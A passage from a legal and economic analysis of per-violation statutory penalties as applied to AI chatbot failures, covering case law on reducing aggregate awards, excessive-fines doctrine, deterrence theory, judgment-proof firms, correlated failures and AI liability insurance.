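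The Ninth Circuit vacated that award in August 2024 because *State Farm* was the wrong test, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024), but it approved counting every sale. Judge Morgan Christen wrote in *Mary Beth Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation* (2024) that counting every sale deters deception, particularly when the product is cheap (quoted in the Daily Journal's *$91.4M Joint Juice verdict may not be dead*, 2024). The buyers then asked for $83 million, calculated from the $500 minimum alone.

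In March 2025 Judge Seeborg applied the *ViSalus* test and again awarded $8.3 million, in the Northern District of California's *Order Awarding Statutory Damages of $8.3 Million on Remand*. He thought $83 million went far beyond what was needed to deter a company that had stopped selling the drink, especially as it also owed nearly $8 million in legal fees and costs. He gave some weight to a New York rule that bars classes from recovering minimum damages in the state's own courts, where the same buyers would have received about $1.4 million.

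The same judge reached the same total under both tests, which suggests that the choice between them may matter less than lawyers think. Judge Seeborg found almost no appellate guidance on how far to cut an award, and the buyers' lawyers conceded that they could give no reason why any particular number below $83 million would be wrong. He settled on $50, the lower of the two minimums, because the legislature had at least chosen that figure for some purpose. But $50 had also been the minimum for false advertising until 2007, when the legislature raised it because the limits were too low to be effective.

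An appeals court is unlikely to review his answer, because the parties moved to settle. The Northern District of California's *(Proposed) Preliminary Approval Order* (2025) reached the docket that December. Tushnet (2025) remarks in *court once again reduces false advertising statutory damages award* that this kind of challenge never seems to work in copyright cases. *Thomas-Rasset* fits that pattern, though copyright plaintiffs usually sue over dozens of works rather than millions.

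| Case | Violations | Full total | Final amount | Final amount per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas-Rasset* | 24 songs | $222,000 (first jury) | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| Joint Juice | 166,249 sales | $83.1 million | $8.3 million, then a proposed settlement | $50 |
| *ViSalus* | 1.85 million calls | $925 million | Undecided | Undecided |
| *Golan* | 3.24 million calls | $1.62 billion | $32.4 million | $10 |
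| *United States v. Dish* | More than 65 million | $280 million (trial judge) | $210 million settlement | About $3 |

The amount per violation falls as the number of violations rises, as it did in Meta's two New Mexico cases. *Dish* involved roughly 390 times as many violations as the Joint Juice case, but Dish agreed to pay only about 25 times as much. The cases involve different laws, and Dish's trial judge had started from profits, so the pattern isn't a rule. Still, judges seem to decide roughly what total is tolerable and work back from it, whatever test they cite.

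### Fines that a government collects

The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause doesn't cover punitive damages in a suit between private parties, so ViSalus could not use it. The clause does cover civil penalties that a government collects at least partly to punish.

A fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense, a test the Supreme Court set by five votes to four in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without filling in the required form. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, but the government sought to take all of it. The Court considered the harm he had caused, which was small, and the maximum fine for his offense under the sentencing guidelines, which was $5,000.

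In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Excessive Fines Clause also binds the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had pleaded guilty to selling a small amount of heroin, although the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. The Court left Indiana's courts to decide whether the seizure was excessive, and they eventually ordered the car returned. After *Timbs*, a company facing a state's chatbot penalties can raise the federal clause if it protects corporations, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

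*Bajakajian* is hard to apply to a per-violation penalty because the authorized maximum grows with the number of violations, and almost any award looks moderate beside a maximum in the billions. California courts use a broader test, which the state's highest court set out in a 2005 case about free cigarettes. They consider the defendant's culpability, how the penalty relates to the harm, penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A small AI company might therefore get a reduction in California that a large one would not, whereas the appeals court in *Dish* told the trial judge not to start with the defendant's wealth.

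Colorado's highest court has gone furthest toward ignoring the total. The state had fined a motel owner $841,200 for going years without workers' compensation insurance, at several hundred dollars a day. In 2019 the court held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, but that judges should ask whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. The motel owner could have stopped the fines on any day by buying insurance. A chatbot company can't choose to stop penalties for a fault it doesn't know about, so the reasoning fits it less well.

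Courts have more experience with large numbers of violations under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who submit false bills to the federal government. A defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology* (2021), a medical practice had billed Medicare for 214 blood tests using the wrong laboratory's certificate. The government lost $755.54, and the practice had to pay about $1.18 million, nearly all of it in penalties at the statutory minimum. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the award, partly because the practice had chosen to submit each claim.

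The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Grant v. Zorn* (2024), where a sleep doctor faced a judgment of nearly $8 million for overbilling public health programs by about $86,000. The court drew on punitive damages cases to hold the judgment excessive. In March 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey allowed a much larger total. A jury had found that the drug company Janssen caused 159,574 false claims by improperly promoting two HIV drugs. The judge set the penalty at $8,000 per claim, which came to $1.28 billion, and added $360 million, three times the government's loss. Janssen appealed.

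The ratio of the total to the loss was about 1,560 in *Yates*, about 92 in *Zorn* and under 14 in the Janssen case. Courts upheld the total with the highest ratio but not one with a much lower ratio, so the ratio can't be the only factor. *Yates* also had the smallest total of the three, which is again consistent with judges reacting to the absolute amount.

### Who sets the amount

In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sued a Virginia developer for filling in wetlands and asked for nearly $23 million, at up to $10,000 a day. The Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in many civil cases in federal court, entitled him to a jury on whether he had broken the law, but that the judge could set the penalty. If the same division applied to a chatbot case, the judge would probably decide what counts as a violation, the jury would count the violations,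 and the judge would set the penalty for each.

Private damages don't always follow that pattern. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that either side in a copyright case can have a jury set statutory damages. The defendant, C. Elvin Feltner, owned television stations that had shown 440 episodes without permission, and a judge had ordered him to pay $20,000 for each. After the ruling, a jury awarded $72,000 for each, which raised the total from $8.8 million to $31.7 million for the same number of violations. The TCPA's $500 is fixed, so a jury has no amount to choose, and in *ViSalus* the judge reserved the decision on whether to triple it.

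Federal agencies have less power to impose penalties than they once did. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The Court reasoned that such penalties are a form of punishment, and that claims seeking punishment belonged before a jury when the Seventh Amendment was written. It found that an exception for certain "public rights," such as immigration and tax collection, did not apply.

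The FCC's fines survived a similar challenge in June 2026 because they don't bind anyone until the government wins a jury trial. According to the Congressional Research Service, the securities regulator could collect by garnishing wages, whereas an unpaid FCC order earns no interest, carries no penalty for nonpayment and can't be held against the company in the agency's other proceedings. The vote was eight to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting because he would have refunded the carriers, who had paid believing they had to. The majority declined to address the carriers' argument for a refund, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

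Congress could use the FCC's procedure for a federal chatbot law. An agency with technical staff could examine the logs, decide what went wrong and propose a penalty, and a company that disagreed could wait for a jury trial. At least eleven other federal statutes work similarly, according to a brief cited by the Congressional Research Service. But nothing happens if the Justice Department doesn't sue, a weakness that robocallers have exploited.

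The Seventh Amendment right to a jury doesn't apply in state courts, and most AI penalty cases so far are state cases. New Mexico used juries to count Meta's violations, but California's highest court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its unfair competition and false advertising laws. If California's suit against OpenAI stays in state court, one judge could decide whether the company broke the law, what counts as a violation, how many there were and the penalty for each. The Excessive Fines Clause would then be one of the few checks on that judge.

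### Many wrongs or one large punishment

One argument against reducing totals is that each person has a separate claim. If a thousand people won $500 each in separate suits, no court would cut the last award because of the other 999. A class action is only a way to hear those claims together, so it shouldn't reduce what each person is owed. Reducing the total also gives the largest offenders the lowest penalty per call, as when ccAdvertising paid $10 for a call that would have cost a smaller caller $500.

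Separate suits on that scale would never happen, however. The Ninth Circuit in *ViSalus* drew on *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003), in which the Second Circuit observed that fixed damages and class actions both exist partly to encourage people to sue. Congress may have chosen $500 because it expected few people to bother. When a class action covers all 1.85 million calls, the company pays for every call an amount that Congress perhaps meant for the rare person who went to court. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't in the TCPA's text, and Congress has had many years to add a cap.

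The claim that aggregation turns compensation into punishment has a mathematical problem. Suppose each violation does harm h, the statutory sum is s and there are N violations. Then

total award ÷ total harm = (N × s) ÷ (N × h) = s ÷ h

The number of violations doesn't change the ratio of penalty to harm or the punitive share of the award. A $500 penalty for a call that did $1 of harm is 500 times the harm, and so is $925 million for 1.85 million such calls. A court that accepts the ratio for one violation can't object to the same ratio in the total merely because the total is bigger.

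To justify a reduction, a court therefore has to compare the total with something that doesn't grow in proportion to N, most obviously fault. An engineer who leaves a warning out of a system prompt makes one mistake, whether the chatbot has 200,000 users or two million. The harm and the penalty grow tenfold, but the blame grows much less, though a company with more users arguably ought to check more carefully. The need for deterrence may also level off, since a company that would fix its product to avoid a $200 million penalty has little more reason to do so when the penalty is $2 billion.

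This version of the argument explains several of the results better than size alone. ccAdvertising ran one campaign for a week under one mistaken belief about consent, and the award against it fell by 98 percent. Dish promised state officials that it would supervise its marketers and then ignored years of warnings, and the Seventh Circuit saw no constitutional problem with a $280 million penalty. ViSalus falls between the two, because it chose to make the calls but broke a consent rule that the FCC later waived. *Thomas-Rasset* and *Yates* involved deliberate acts repeated a modest number of times.

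### A fault that does little provable harm

Suppose a law gives each affected user $1,000 without requiring proof of injury. A chatbot's system prompt leaves out a required disclosure that users are talking to a machine, and two million people use the chatbot before the company fixes the prompt. None of them can show a financial loss. If the judge treats the total as just the sum of two million separate wrongs, the company owes $2 billion. Otherwise, the result depends on which earlier case the judge finds most similar.

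| Approach | Total | Average per user |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $2 billion | $1,000 |
| 15 percent of users claim, as the *ViSalus* judge suggested | $300 million | $150 |
| Cut to 10 percent, as for Joint Juice | $200 million | $100 |
| Cut to 2 percent, as in *Golan* | $40 million | $20 |
| About $4 per violation, as in *Dish* | $8 million | $4 |

The highest total is 250 times the lowest. A company's lawyers could cite a real decision for any of these totals, but none is a prediction, since judges don't mechanically apply percentages from other cases. That uncertainty is a serious defect in current law. It hurts users as well as companies, because lawyers deciding whether to take a case can't tell whether it is worth $2 billion or $8 million.

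Under the *ViSalus* factors, this company would have a fairly good argument for a reduction because it made one mistake, corrected it promptly and caused no measurable loss. It is less clear that the violation was technical, because the whole purpose of the law may be to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and omitting the notice would then be a fully substantive violation. The company would also have to address *Williams*, in which the Court treated "numberless opportunities" to break the law as a reason for a stiff penalty, since a chatbot with millions of users offers such opportunities.

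The argument is much weaker if managers knew the notice was missing and didn't add it, because the fault would then have grown with the number of violations. A judge could also limit the reduction to the period before they knew, but none of these courts seems to have tried that.

If a state brought the case instead, the company could add an excessive fines defense, but that defense can fail even when losses are small, as it did in *Yates*, where the medical practice had cost the government less than $800. Where the law sets only a maximum, a judge can avoid the constitutional question by choosing a low sum, as in the Ashford case. Constitutional limits matter most in a private class action over one honest mistake, when the law sets a fixed sum with no cap.

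## What deterrence theory says about the size of the total

Judges who cut a large award rarely explain why the new amount is right. Economists who study law enforcement would set the penalty so that the company treats the harm it does to other people as one of its own costs. That amount depends on how much harm each violation does and how likely the company is to have to pay. In the simplest version of the theory, it doesn't depend on the number of violations.

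### The standard result

Suppose a company chooses how much care, x, to take with a chatbot. Care includes testing, monitoring and better training, and it costs c(x). The chatbot holds N conversations and fails in a share q(x) of them, which falls as care rises. The law sets a penalty of s per failure, and the company has a probability p of having to pay it. A company that cares only about its average costs will choose x to minimize

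c(x) + p × s × N × q(x)

If each failure does harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes

c(x) + h × N × q(x)

The penalty doesn't appear in the second expression because it only moves money from one party to another. The two expressions are the same when

s = h ÷ p

N multiplies both the penalty and the harm, so it cancels.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed that when offenders have no chance of escape, the fine should equal the marginal harm plus the marginal cost of catching and convicting them. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, account for the chance of escape by dividing the harm by the probability of detection, a formula they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch 25 percent of offenders, the fine should be $4,000, which makes the expected fine $1,000.

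A huge total is therefore not excessive in itself. If a failure does $50 of harm and the company has a 50 percent chance of having to pay for it, the right penalty is $100 per failure, or $5 billion for 50 million failures. A $100 penalty would be too much for a failure that did $5 of harm and that the company was certain to pay for, even if there were only two such failures.

A company can usually choose how much care to take, and more care is worthwhile when one model serves more people. A bigger total penalty may add little reason, though, to make a single repair with a known price. Suppose each failure does $1 of harm and spending x dollars on care gives a failure rate of 10,000 ÷ x. Spending $1 million then gives a failure rate of 1 percent, and spending $2 million halves it. The best amount to spend is $1 million with 100 million conversations and $2 million with 400 million. A penalty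 of h ÷ p per failure leads the company to the right amount in both cases, because the total penalty grows with the number of conversations.

In the same example, an excessive sum would lead the company to spend more on extra care than the harm it prevents. If the company has a 10 percent chance of paying, the right sum is $10. With a sum of $1,000, it would spend $10 million on care for its 100 million conversations instead of $1 million. The extra $9 million would prevent 900,000 failures, which would have done only $900,000 of harm. Users would probably bear much of the extra cost through higher prices or a more restricted product.

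This kind of waste mostly arises under strict liability, where a company pays for every failure however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a fine above h ÷ p causes no such waste under a fault-based rule, because a company can avoid the fine by taking the required care. They add that companies may still overspend if courts sometimes mistakenly punish careful ones. The TCPA's defense for callers with reasonable Do-Not-Call procedures works somewhat like a fault-based rule, but its $500 minimum for robocalls does not.

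The formula also assumes that the company weighs the benefits of each conversation as well as the harm, which it may not do if the product is free. Suppose a conversation earns the company 1 cent, is worth 20 cents to the user and does an average of 5 cents of harm. A correctly set penalty would cost the company 5 cents, so unless the company could charge users, it would stop offering the service even though the service does more good than harm.

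A deeper objection is that the theory permits a company to break the law whenever it gains more than its victims lose. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that some writers would not count such gains, and that society would then want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. A legislature might reasonably take this view of a user's right to know that they are talking to a machine. But the view is hard to apply to failures that no developer can eliminate, because complete deterrence would mean having no chatbot.

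### One sum for very different harms

A fixed penalty per violation can equal h ÷ p for only one level of harm. Suppose one fault omits a disclosure in a million conversations and does $1 of harm in each, or $1 million in total. Another withholds a crisis referral from 1,000 people and does an average of $10,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. At $1,000 per violation, the first fault costs the company $1 billion and the second costs it $1 million. The company would have a thousand times as much financial reason to fix the disclosure fault, although the referral fault does ten times as much harm.

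Setting the sum at the average harm would not fix this, since the engineers would still have the same reason to work on the wrong fault. SB 243 helps a little by letting users recover actual damages when those exceed $1,000. That would raise the cost of the missing referrals to $10 million, but the disclosure fault would still cost 100 times as much. Setting different sums for different duties would work better. In Polinsky and Shavell's ideal, a polluter's expected fine rises from $100 to $500 when it dumps five gallons of waste instead of one, because each gallon does $100 of harm.

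### The chance of paying rises with scale

The number of violations cancels out only if the chance of detection stays the same as their number grows. When many conversations share a fault, the chance of detection probably rises, because more affected users make more complaints. Once one complaint reaches a lawyer or regulator, they may be able to use the operator's logs to prove all the other failures too.

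Suppose each affected user has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making a complaint that leads to a case, and one case exposes every failure. With n affected users,

p = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If the fault does $1 of harm to each user, the penalties that match the harm are:

| Affected users | Chance of a case | Right sum per user | Right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $100.50 | $100,500 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | $10.51 | $105,100 |
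| 100,000 | 63% | $1.58 | $158,200 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | $1.00 | $1 million |

The right total hardly changes until the fault has reached tens of thousands of people, and after that it grows almost in proportion to the number of users. A per-person penalty that suits a fault affecting 1,000 people would be about 100 times too high for one affecting a million. This seems the best economic argument for cutting very large awards: the total is excessive because the court is applying a sum that the legislature chose for violations that usually go unpunished to violations that were almost certain to be punished.

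The cost of enforcement supports the same conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell would add the public cost of imposing a fine to h ÷ p. If a lawsuit costs the public $5 million, this adds $5,000 per violation when the case covers 1,000 violations, but $5 when it covers a million.

Scheuerman (2009), in *Due Process Forgotten*, warns that combining class actions with fixed damages risks overdeterrence, with "absurd liability exposure" that can reach billions of dollars. In the formula, a class action raises p while s stays the same. That is a sound reason to lower s, but not to get rid of class actions. Public Citizen's *Positive-value claims and class-action deterrence* quotes law professor Keith Hylton's finding that, for claims large enough to bring individually, each victim's probability of suing without class actions falls toward zero as the number of victims grows.

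Judges who apply this reasoning have to avoid hindsight when they estimate a company's chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. By the time of a trial, that chance is gone, and the logs may leave little doubt about any of the violations. But the company decided how much care to take when it might still have escaped. If a failure does $10 of harm and the fault had a 20 percent chance of coming to light, the right sum is $50. A judge who cut it to $10 because the violations had now been proved would leave similar companies expecting to pay $2 for every $10 of harm.

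A different criticism comes from copyright law. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* argues that the deterrence argument is gravely flawed when courts make individual infringers pay large multiples of the harm, because the theory considers only welfare. The result looks unfair because the person who gets caught pays for everyone who doesn't. It is less unfair when the defendant is a company with millions of users, because many of the undetected failures were probably its own.

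If p falls to zero, no penalty is high enough to deter. That is one objection to the 2025 proposals in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supported a moratorium because he thought a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The case for AI liability* that a moratorium could replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Penalties from many states do not by themselves make the total too large, provided that each state charges only for harm to its own residents. Frazier's concern has more force if states set the amounts with little regard for harm, as the tenfold difference between Nebraska's and Idaho's claims against OpenAI suggests they do.

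### When it pays not to know

Charging more for violations that a company knew about makes sense as punishment, but it can discourage the company from looking for faults.

Suppose a model may have a fault that would produce a million violations. The penalty is $500 per violation, or $1,500 if the company knew of the fault, and the company has a 10 percent chance of having to pay in either case. If the fault exists, the expected penalty is $50 million if the company never learns of it and $150 million if the company finds it and doesn't fix it.

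If a repair costs $20 million, the company should test, because finding the fault would save it $30 million. But suppose the only repair is to retrain the model and delay the release, costing $80 million. A company that found the fault would pay for the repair, since $80 million is less than $150 million. That would leave it $30 million worse off than if it had never tested, so it would decline even a free test. The higher sum for known violations encourages repairs once a company has tested, and it discourages testing only when the repair would cost more than the ordinary expected penalty. Repairing many language model faults may cost more than that, because developers can reduce a tendency such as claiming to be human but often can't remove it.

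Written test results can also raise the chance of paying a penalty. If a report of the fault increased p from 10 to 40 percent, even the ordinary $500 would produce an expected penalty of $200 million. The company could reduce the expected penalty by not writing the report or by deleting its logs early.

Florida's definition of willfulness partly solves the problem because it also covers a company that should have known. A company that skips the test is therefore not protected by its ignorance if a reasonable company would have run it. Texas goes further by giving companies a defense for violations they discover through their own testing, which can remove liability altogether.

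*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them. It quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company. If the law requires records and outsiders examine them, the incentive may reverse, because developers can no longer gain by staying silent and may start competing to show good practice.

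*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. The disagreement arises partly because that paper is largely about negligence, where a record of careful testing can show that the developer did nothing wrong. Under a strict penalty for each violation, the same record is no defense. It might persuade a judge to choose a lower sum, but only where the statute allows one.

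### When the company can't pay

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one. Such a person has too little reason to be careful or to avoid a risky activity altogether.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay in full from defendants who never come to court. Legislatures can make up for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising the sum per violation, but a higher sum does not further deter a company that already stands to lose everything.

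Correlated failures make the problem much worse. Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets, its chatbot holds 100 million conversations a year, and the law charges $1,000 per failing conversation. For simplicity, assume the company always has to pay if it can.

In one case, each conversation has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. The company can expect a million failures and a bill of $1 billion, give or take about $1 million. It can pay that bill, and it would be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year to prevent these failures.

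In the other case, the chatbot has a 99 percent chance of working perfectly and a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every conversation fail. The expected number of failures is again a million. But if the fault occurs, the company owes $100 billion and pays only $10 billion, so

expected payment = 0.01 × $10 billion = $0.1 billion

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
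| Expected failures | 1 million | 1 million |
| Largest likely bill | About $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Most the company can pay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected payment | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |

The company has one-tenth as much reason to prevent the shared fault as to prevent the independent failures. Raising the penalty to $5,000 would make the independent failures cost $5 billion, and doubling the number of conversations would double their cost, but neither change would affect the $0.1 billion expected payment for the shared fault. The company could save money by moving from several models to one, if that replaced many independent failures with a small chance of a failure in every conversation.

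Whether $0.1 billion is too little depends on the harm. A payment of $10 billion for 100 million failing conversations is $100 per conversation. If each failure does more than $100 of harm, the company has too little reason to prevent the shared fault. If each does $50 of harm, even the reduced payment is twice the harm, and the payment for independent failures is 20 times the harm. In that case, the asset limit happens to offset part of the effect of an excessive penalty.

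The limit also weakens the company's incentive to repair a fault quickly. At $1,000 per failing conversation, penalties use up all the company's assets after 10 million failures, which takes about 37 days at this rate of use. After that, more failures cost the company nothing, so penalties give it no reason to hurry the repair. Managers may still want to hurry to save their reputations, and shareholders may want the same because they hope that a court will reduce the total or that the case will settle.

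The example is extreme, since few faults would break every conversation for a year, but its assumption about correlation is plausible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats failures among AI agents that share a base model as almost perfectly correlated. A bank that runs many such agents should therefore add up their potential losses, without assuming that some agents will do well when others do badly. Many AI companies also have far less than $10 billion. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of Shavell's problem, because many providers are young companies with little money.

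A fault-based rule does somewhat better here. Suppose reasonable testing would halve the chance of the shared fault, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Under strict liability, the testing would save the company $50 million in expected payments. Under a fault-based rule, if the testing met the legal standard of care, it would save the whole $100 million, because the company would owe nothing even if the fault occurred. Shavell found the same advantage in his model, though a company with very few assets would still ignore the standard.

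### Comparing penalty designs

The table applies several designs to the shared fault. It assumes the company has two million users and annual turnover of $5 billion. The declining sums are $1,000 for each of the first 1,000 failures, $100 for each of the next 99,000, and $10 for each one after that.

| Design | Payment if every conversation fails | Expected payment | Cost of one more failure after the first 10 million |
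|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per conversation | $10 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1,000 per person | $2 billion | $20 million | $1,000 for a new person, otherwise nothing |
| $1,000 per conversation, capped at $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Declining sums | $1.01 billion | $10.1 million | $10 |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $150 million | $1.5 million | Nothing |

If the penalty is counted per person harmed, the company can afford it, so each additional victim increases what it pays. The expected payment falls to $20 million, but that may be correct, because the two cases aren't equally bad if repeated failures do a person no further harm. Independent failures at 1 percent would affect about 790,000 of the two million users in a year, while the shared fault would affect an average of only 20,000, because it would probably never happen. Counting people works less well when each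 failure does new harm, as when a chatbot gives the same patient different dangerous advice every week.

A low cap removes nearly all of the incentive. A $500,000 cap takes effect at 500 failures. In the earlier example, where the failure rate was 10,000 ÷ x, the company would have to spend $2 billion on care to get below that number, so it wouldn't try. The case for a cap is that it makes the cost predictable, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that fines should usually be lower for people who dislike risk. That may matter to a small company, but it hardly justifies a cap this far below the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. That is at most a tenth of a cent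 per dollar of damage. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the law because its main purpose is to make companies report risks and incidents.

Penalties that decline as failures accumulate fit the theory well if p rises with the size of a fault. The company still pays something for every failure, and it can afford the total for longer. But it is hard to decide how far the penalty should fall at each step. If a failure does $1,000 of harm, charging $10 for the ten-millionth one is far too little, however likely the company is to pay.

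Economists have disagreed about turnover-based fines since long before the EU adopted them for AI. Becker argued that a fine should depend on the harm and not on the offender's wealth. Bentham thought fixed fines were unequal and wanted fines to take a share of the offender's fortune. Bentham's view suits individuals better than companies. Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, but a company has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 million loss whether it is large or small. If two companies have the same fault and do the same harm, but one has 100 times the turnover, a fine of 3 percent of turnover gives the larger one 100 times the reason to prevent that fault. The practical advantage of using turnover is that a company can usually pay 3 percent of it.

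A cure period gives a company a strong reason to repair a fault after a warning, but little reason to find it earlier. If a regulator notices a fault after 90 days and the company repairs it within the next 30, about 33 million of the 100 million conversations a year could fail without any penalty. Legislatures could reduce this problem by offering the cure period only to companies that tested for that kind of fault before release.

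A better way to avoid discouraging testing is to lower the fine for violations that a company reports itself. Polinsky and Shavell suppose that a fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 percent, so an offender expects to pay $100. If the fine for those who report themselves is $99, they will report, and deterrence hardly changes. For a million violations, the company would pay a certain $99 million instead of risking $1 billion. It would also lose almost nothing by discovering a fault, so it would have much less reason to avoid looking, provided that reporting the fault doesn't trigger the higher penalty for known violations.

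Limited assets weaken this remedy too. A company with $500 million would expect to lose only $50 million by keeping quiet, so it would not pay $99 million to confess. Private lawsuits also weaken it, because a regulator's discount is worth little if users can still sue for $1,000 each over the fault the company has just announced.

Lawmakers could also penalize the risky decision instead of its results. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of a rupture that would do $10 million of harm. Its owner may not have $10 million, but might be able to pay a $1 million fine for using the tank, which would deter just as well. If each failing conversation does $1,000 of harm, a $1 billion fine for releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of the shared fault would restore the full incentive, and the company could pay it. However, a regulator would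 have to know the probability of the fault in advance, and nobody knows it for a new model.

As a middle option, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still can. This approach requires less foresight than a fine on release because it uses real incidents as evidence. But making near misses very expensive also gives companies another reason to hide them.

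### Whether insurers could supply the missing incentive

Compulsory insurance directly addresses the asset limit. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium for a 1 percent risk would be $1 billion, ten times its expected payment without insurance. Few companies would buy that policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

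Requiring the company to hold $100 billion of its own would be much cruder. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) notes that asset requirements can keep out companies that ought to operate. This one would exclude nearly every company, including those that could easily afford the $1 billion of expected liability.

The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's 1986 model, an insurer that can see how careful a company is charges less for more care, so the company takes the right amount. If the insurer can't see this, it charges the same premium however careful the company is, and a fully insured company takes no care. Leaving the company uninsured would have been safer, because it would then have had at least its own $10 billion at risk.

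Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will mostly be unable to tell how safe a company's systems are. They point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often saved nothing. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, for fear of helping plaintiffs. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater liability for AI to produce similar efforts to limit lawsuits without making the systems much safer.

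Trout (2026), a research fellow at an AI insurance start-up, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can do some good even if they can't measure care. Premiums that rise with the scale of deployment still make a company pay for exposing more people, which addresses Shavell's concern about too much risky activity. Trout adds that insurers can test a live AI system quite cheaply and that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' defenses continuously. *Operational Agency* (2026) also predicts that AI insurance will follow the path of cyber insurance, but toward premiums that reward specific safety practices.

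The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety, and wants transparency laws to prevent this. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since companies have little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. The main dispute is whether insurers would learn to judge AI risks quickly enough. Trout's best evidence is from nuclear power, where insurers estimated from very little data that there would be one serious incident per 400 reactor years. That was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. This is encouraging, but reactors change much more slowly than language models.

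Correlated losses are a problem for insurers too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frequent system updates reduce this risk somewhat, since a hidden fault has less time to spread. But it also warns that a single appellate ruling could increase many policyholders' losses simultaneously. A decision like *Cothron*, applied to chatbots, could have this effect by multiplying every operator's exposure.

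Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage, so they might be unable to obey a law that simply required it. He suggests that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If that failed, the government could require coverage for catastrophic risks and make insurers offer it through a shared pool. Either arrangement would probably cover injuries and property damage more readily than it would cover a $100 billion statutory penalty.

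Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, doubts that more insurance would help the people it is meant to protect. Many already have health insurance, so strict liability would make them pay twice for the same protection, once in premiums and again in the price of AI products. They would be worse off if that extra cost exceeded the value of the added safety. His argument applies mainly to injuries, since health insurance doesn't cover a missing chatbot disclosure. But users would still pay in advance for a $1,000 award through the price of the product, and most would probably never have chosen to buy that coverage.

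A company might also be unable to insure against these penalties. Shavell notes that an insurance contract may be void if it covers conduct against public policy. A court that saw a civil penalty as punishment might require the company to pay it from its own funds. Compulsory insurance could then cover users' actual losses, but the company could still pay the multiplied fixed sums only up to the value of its assets.

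## How firms have responded

Companies seldom cite a penalty clause as the reason for a product change. They have usually also faced injury suits, court orders and bad publicity before they act, and any of these could be the reason. The clearest evidence comes from changes that a company made only in the states with the penalties, or that it publicly attributed to lawsuits.

### Consent forms in Illinois

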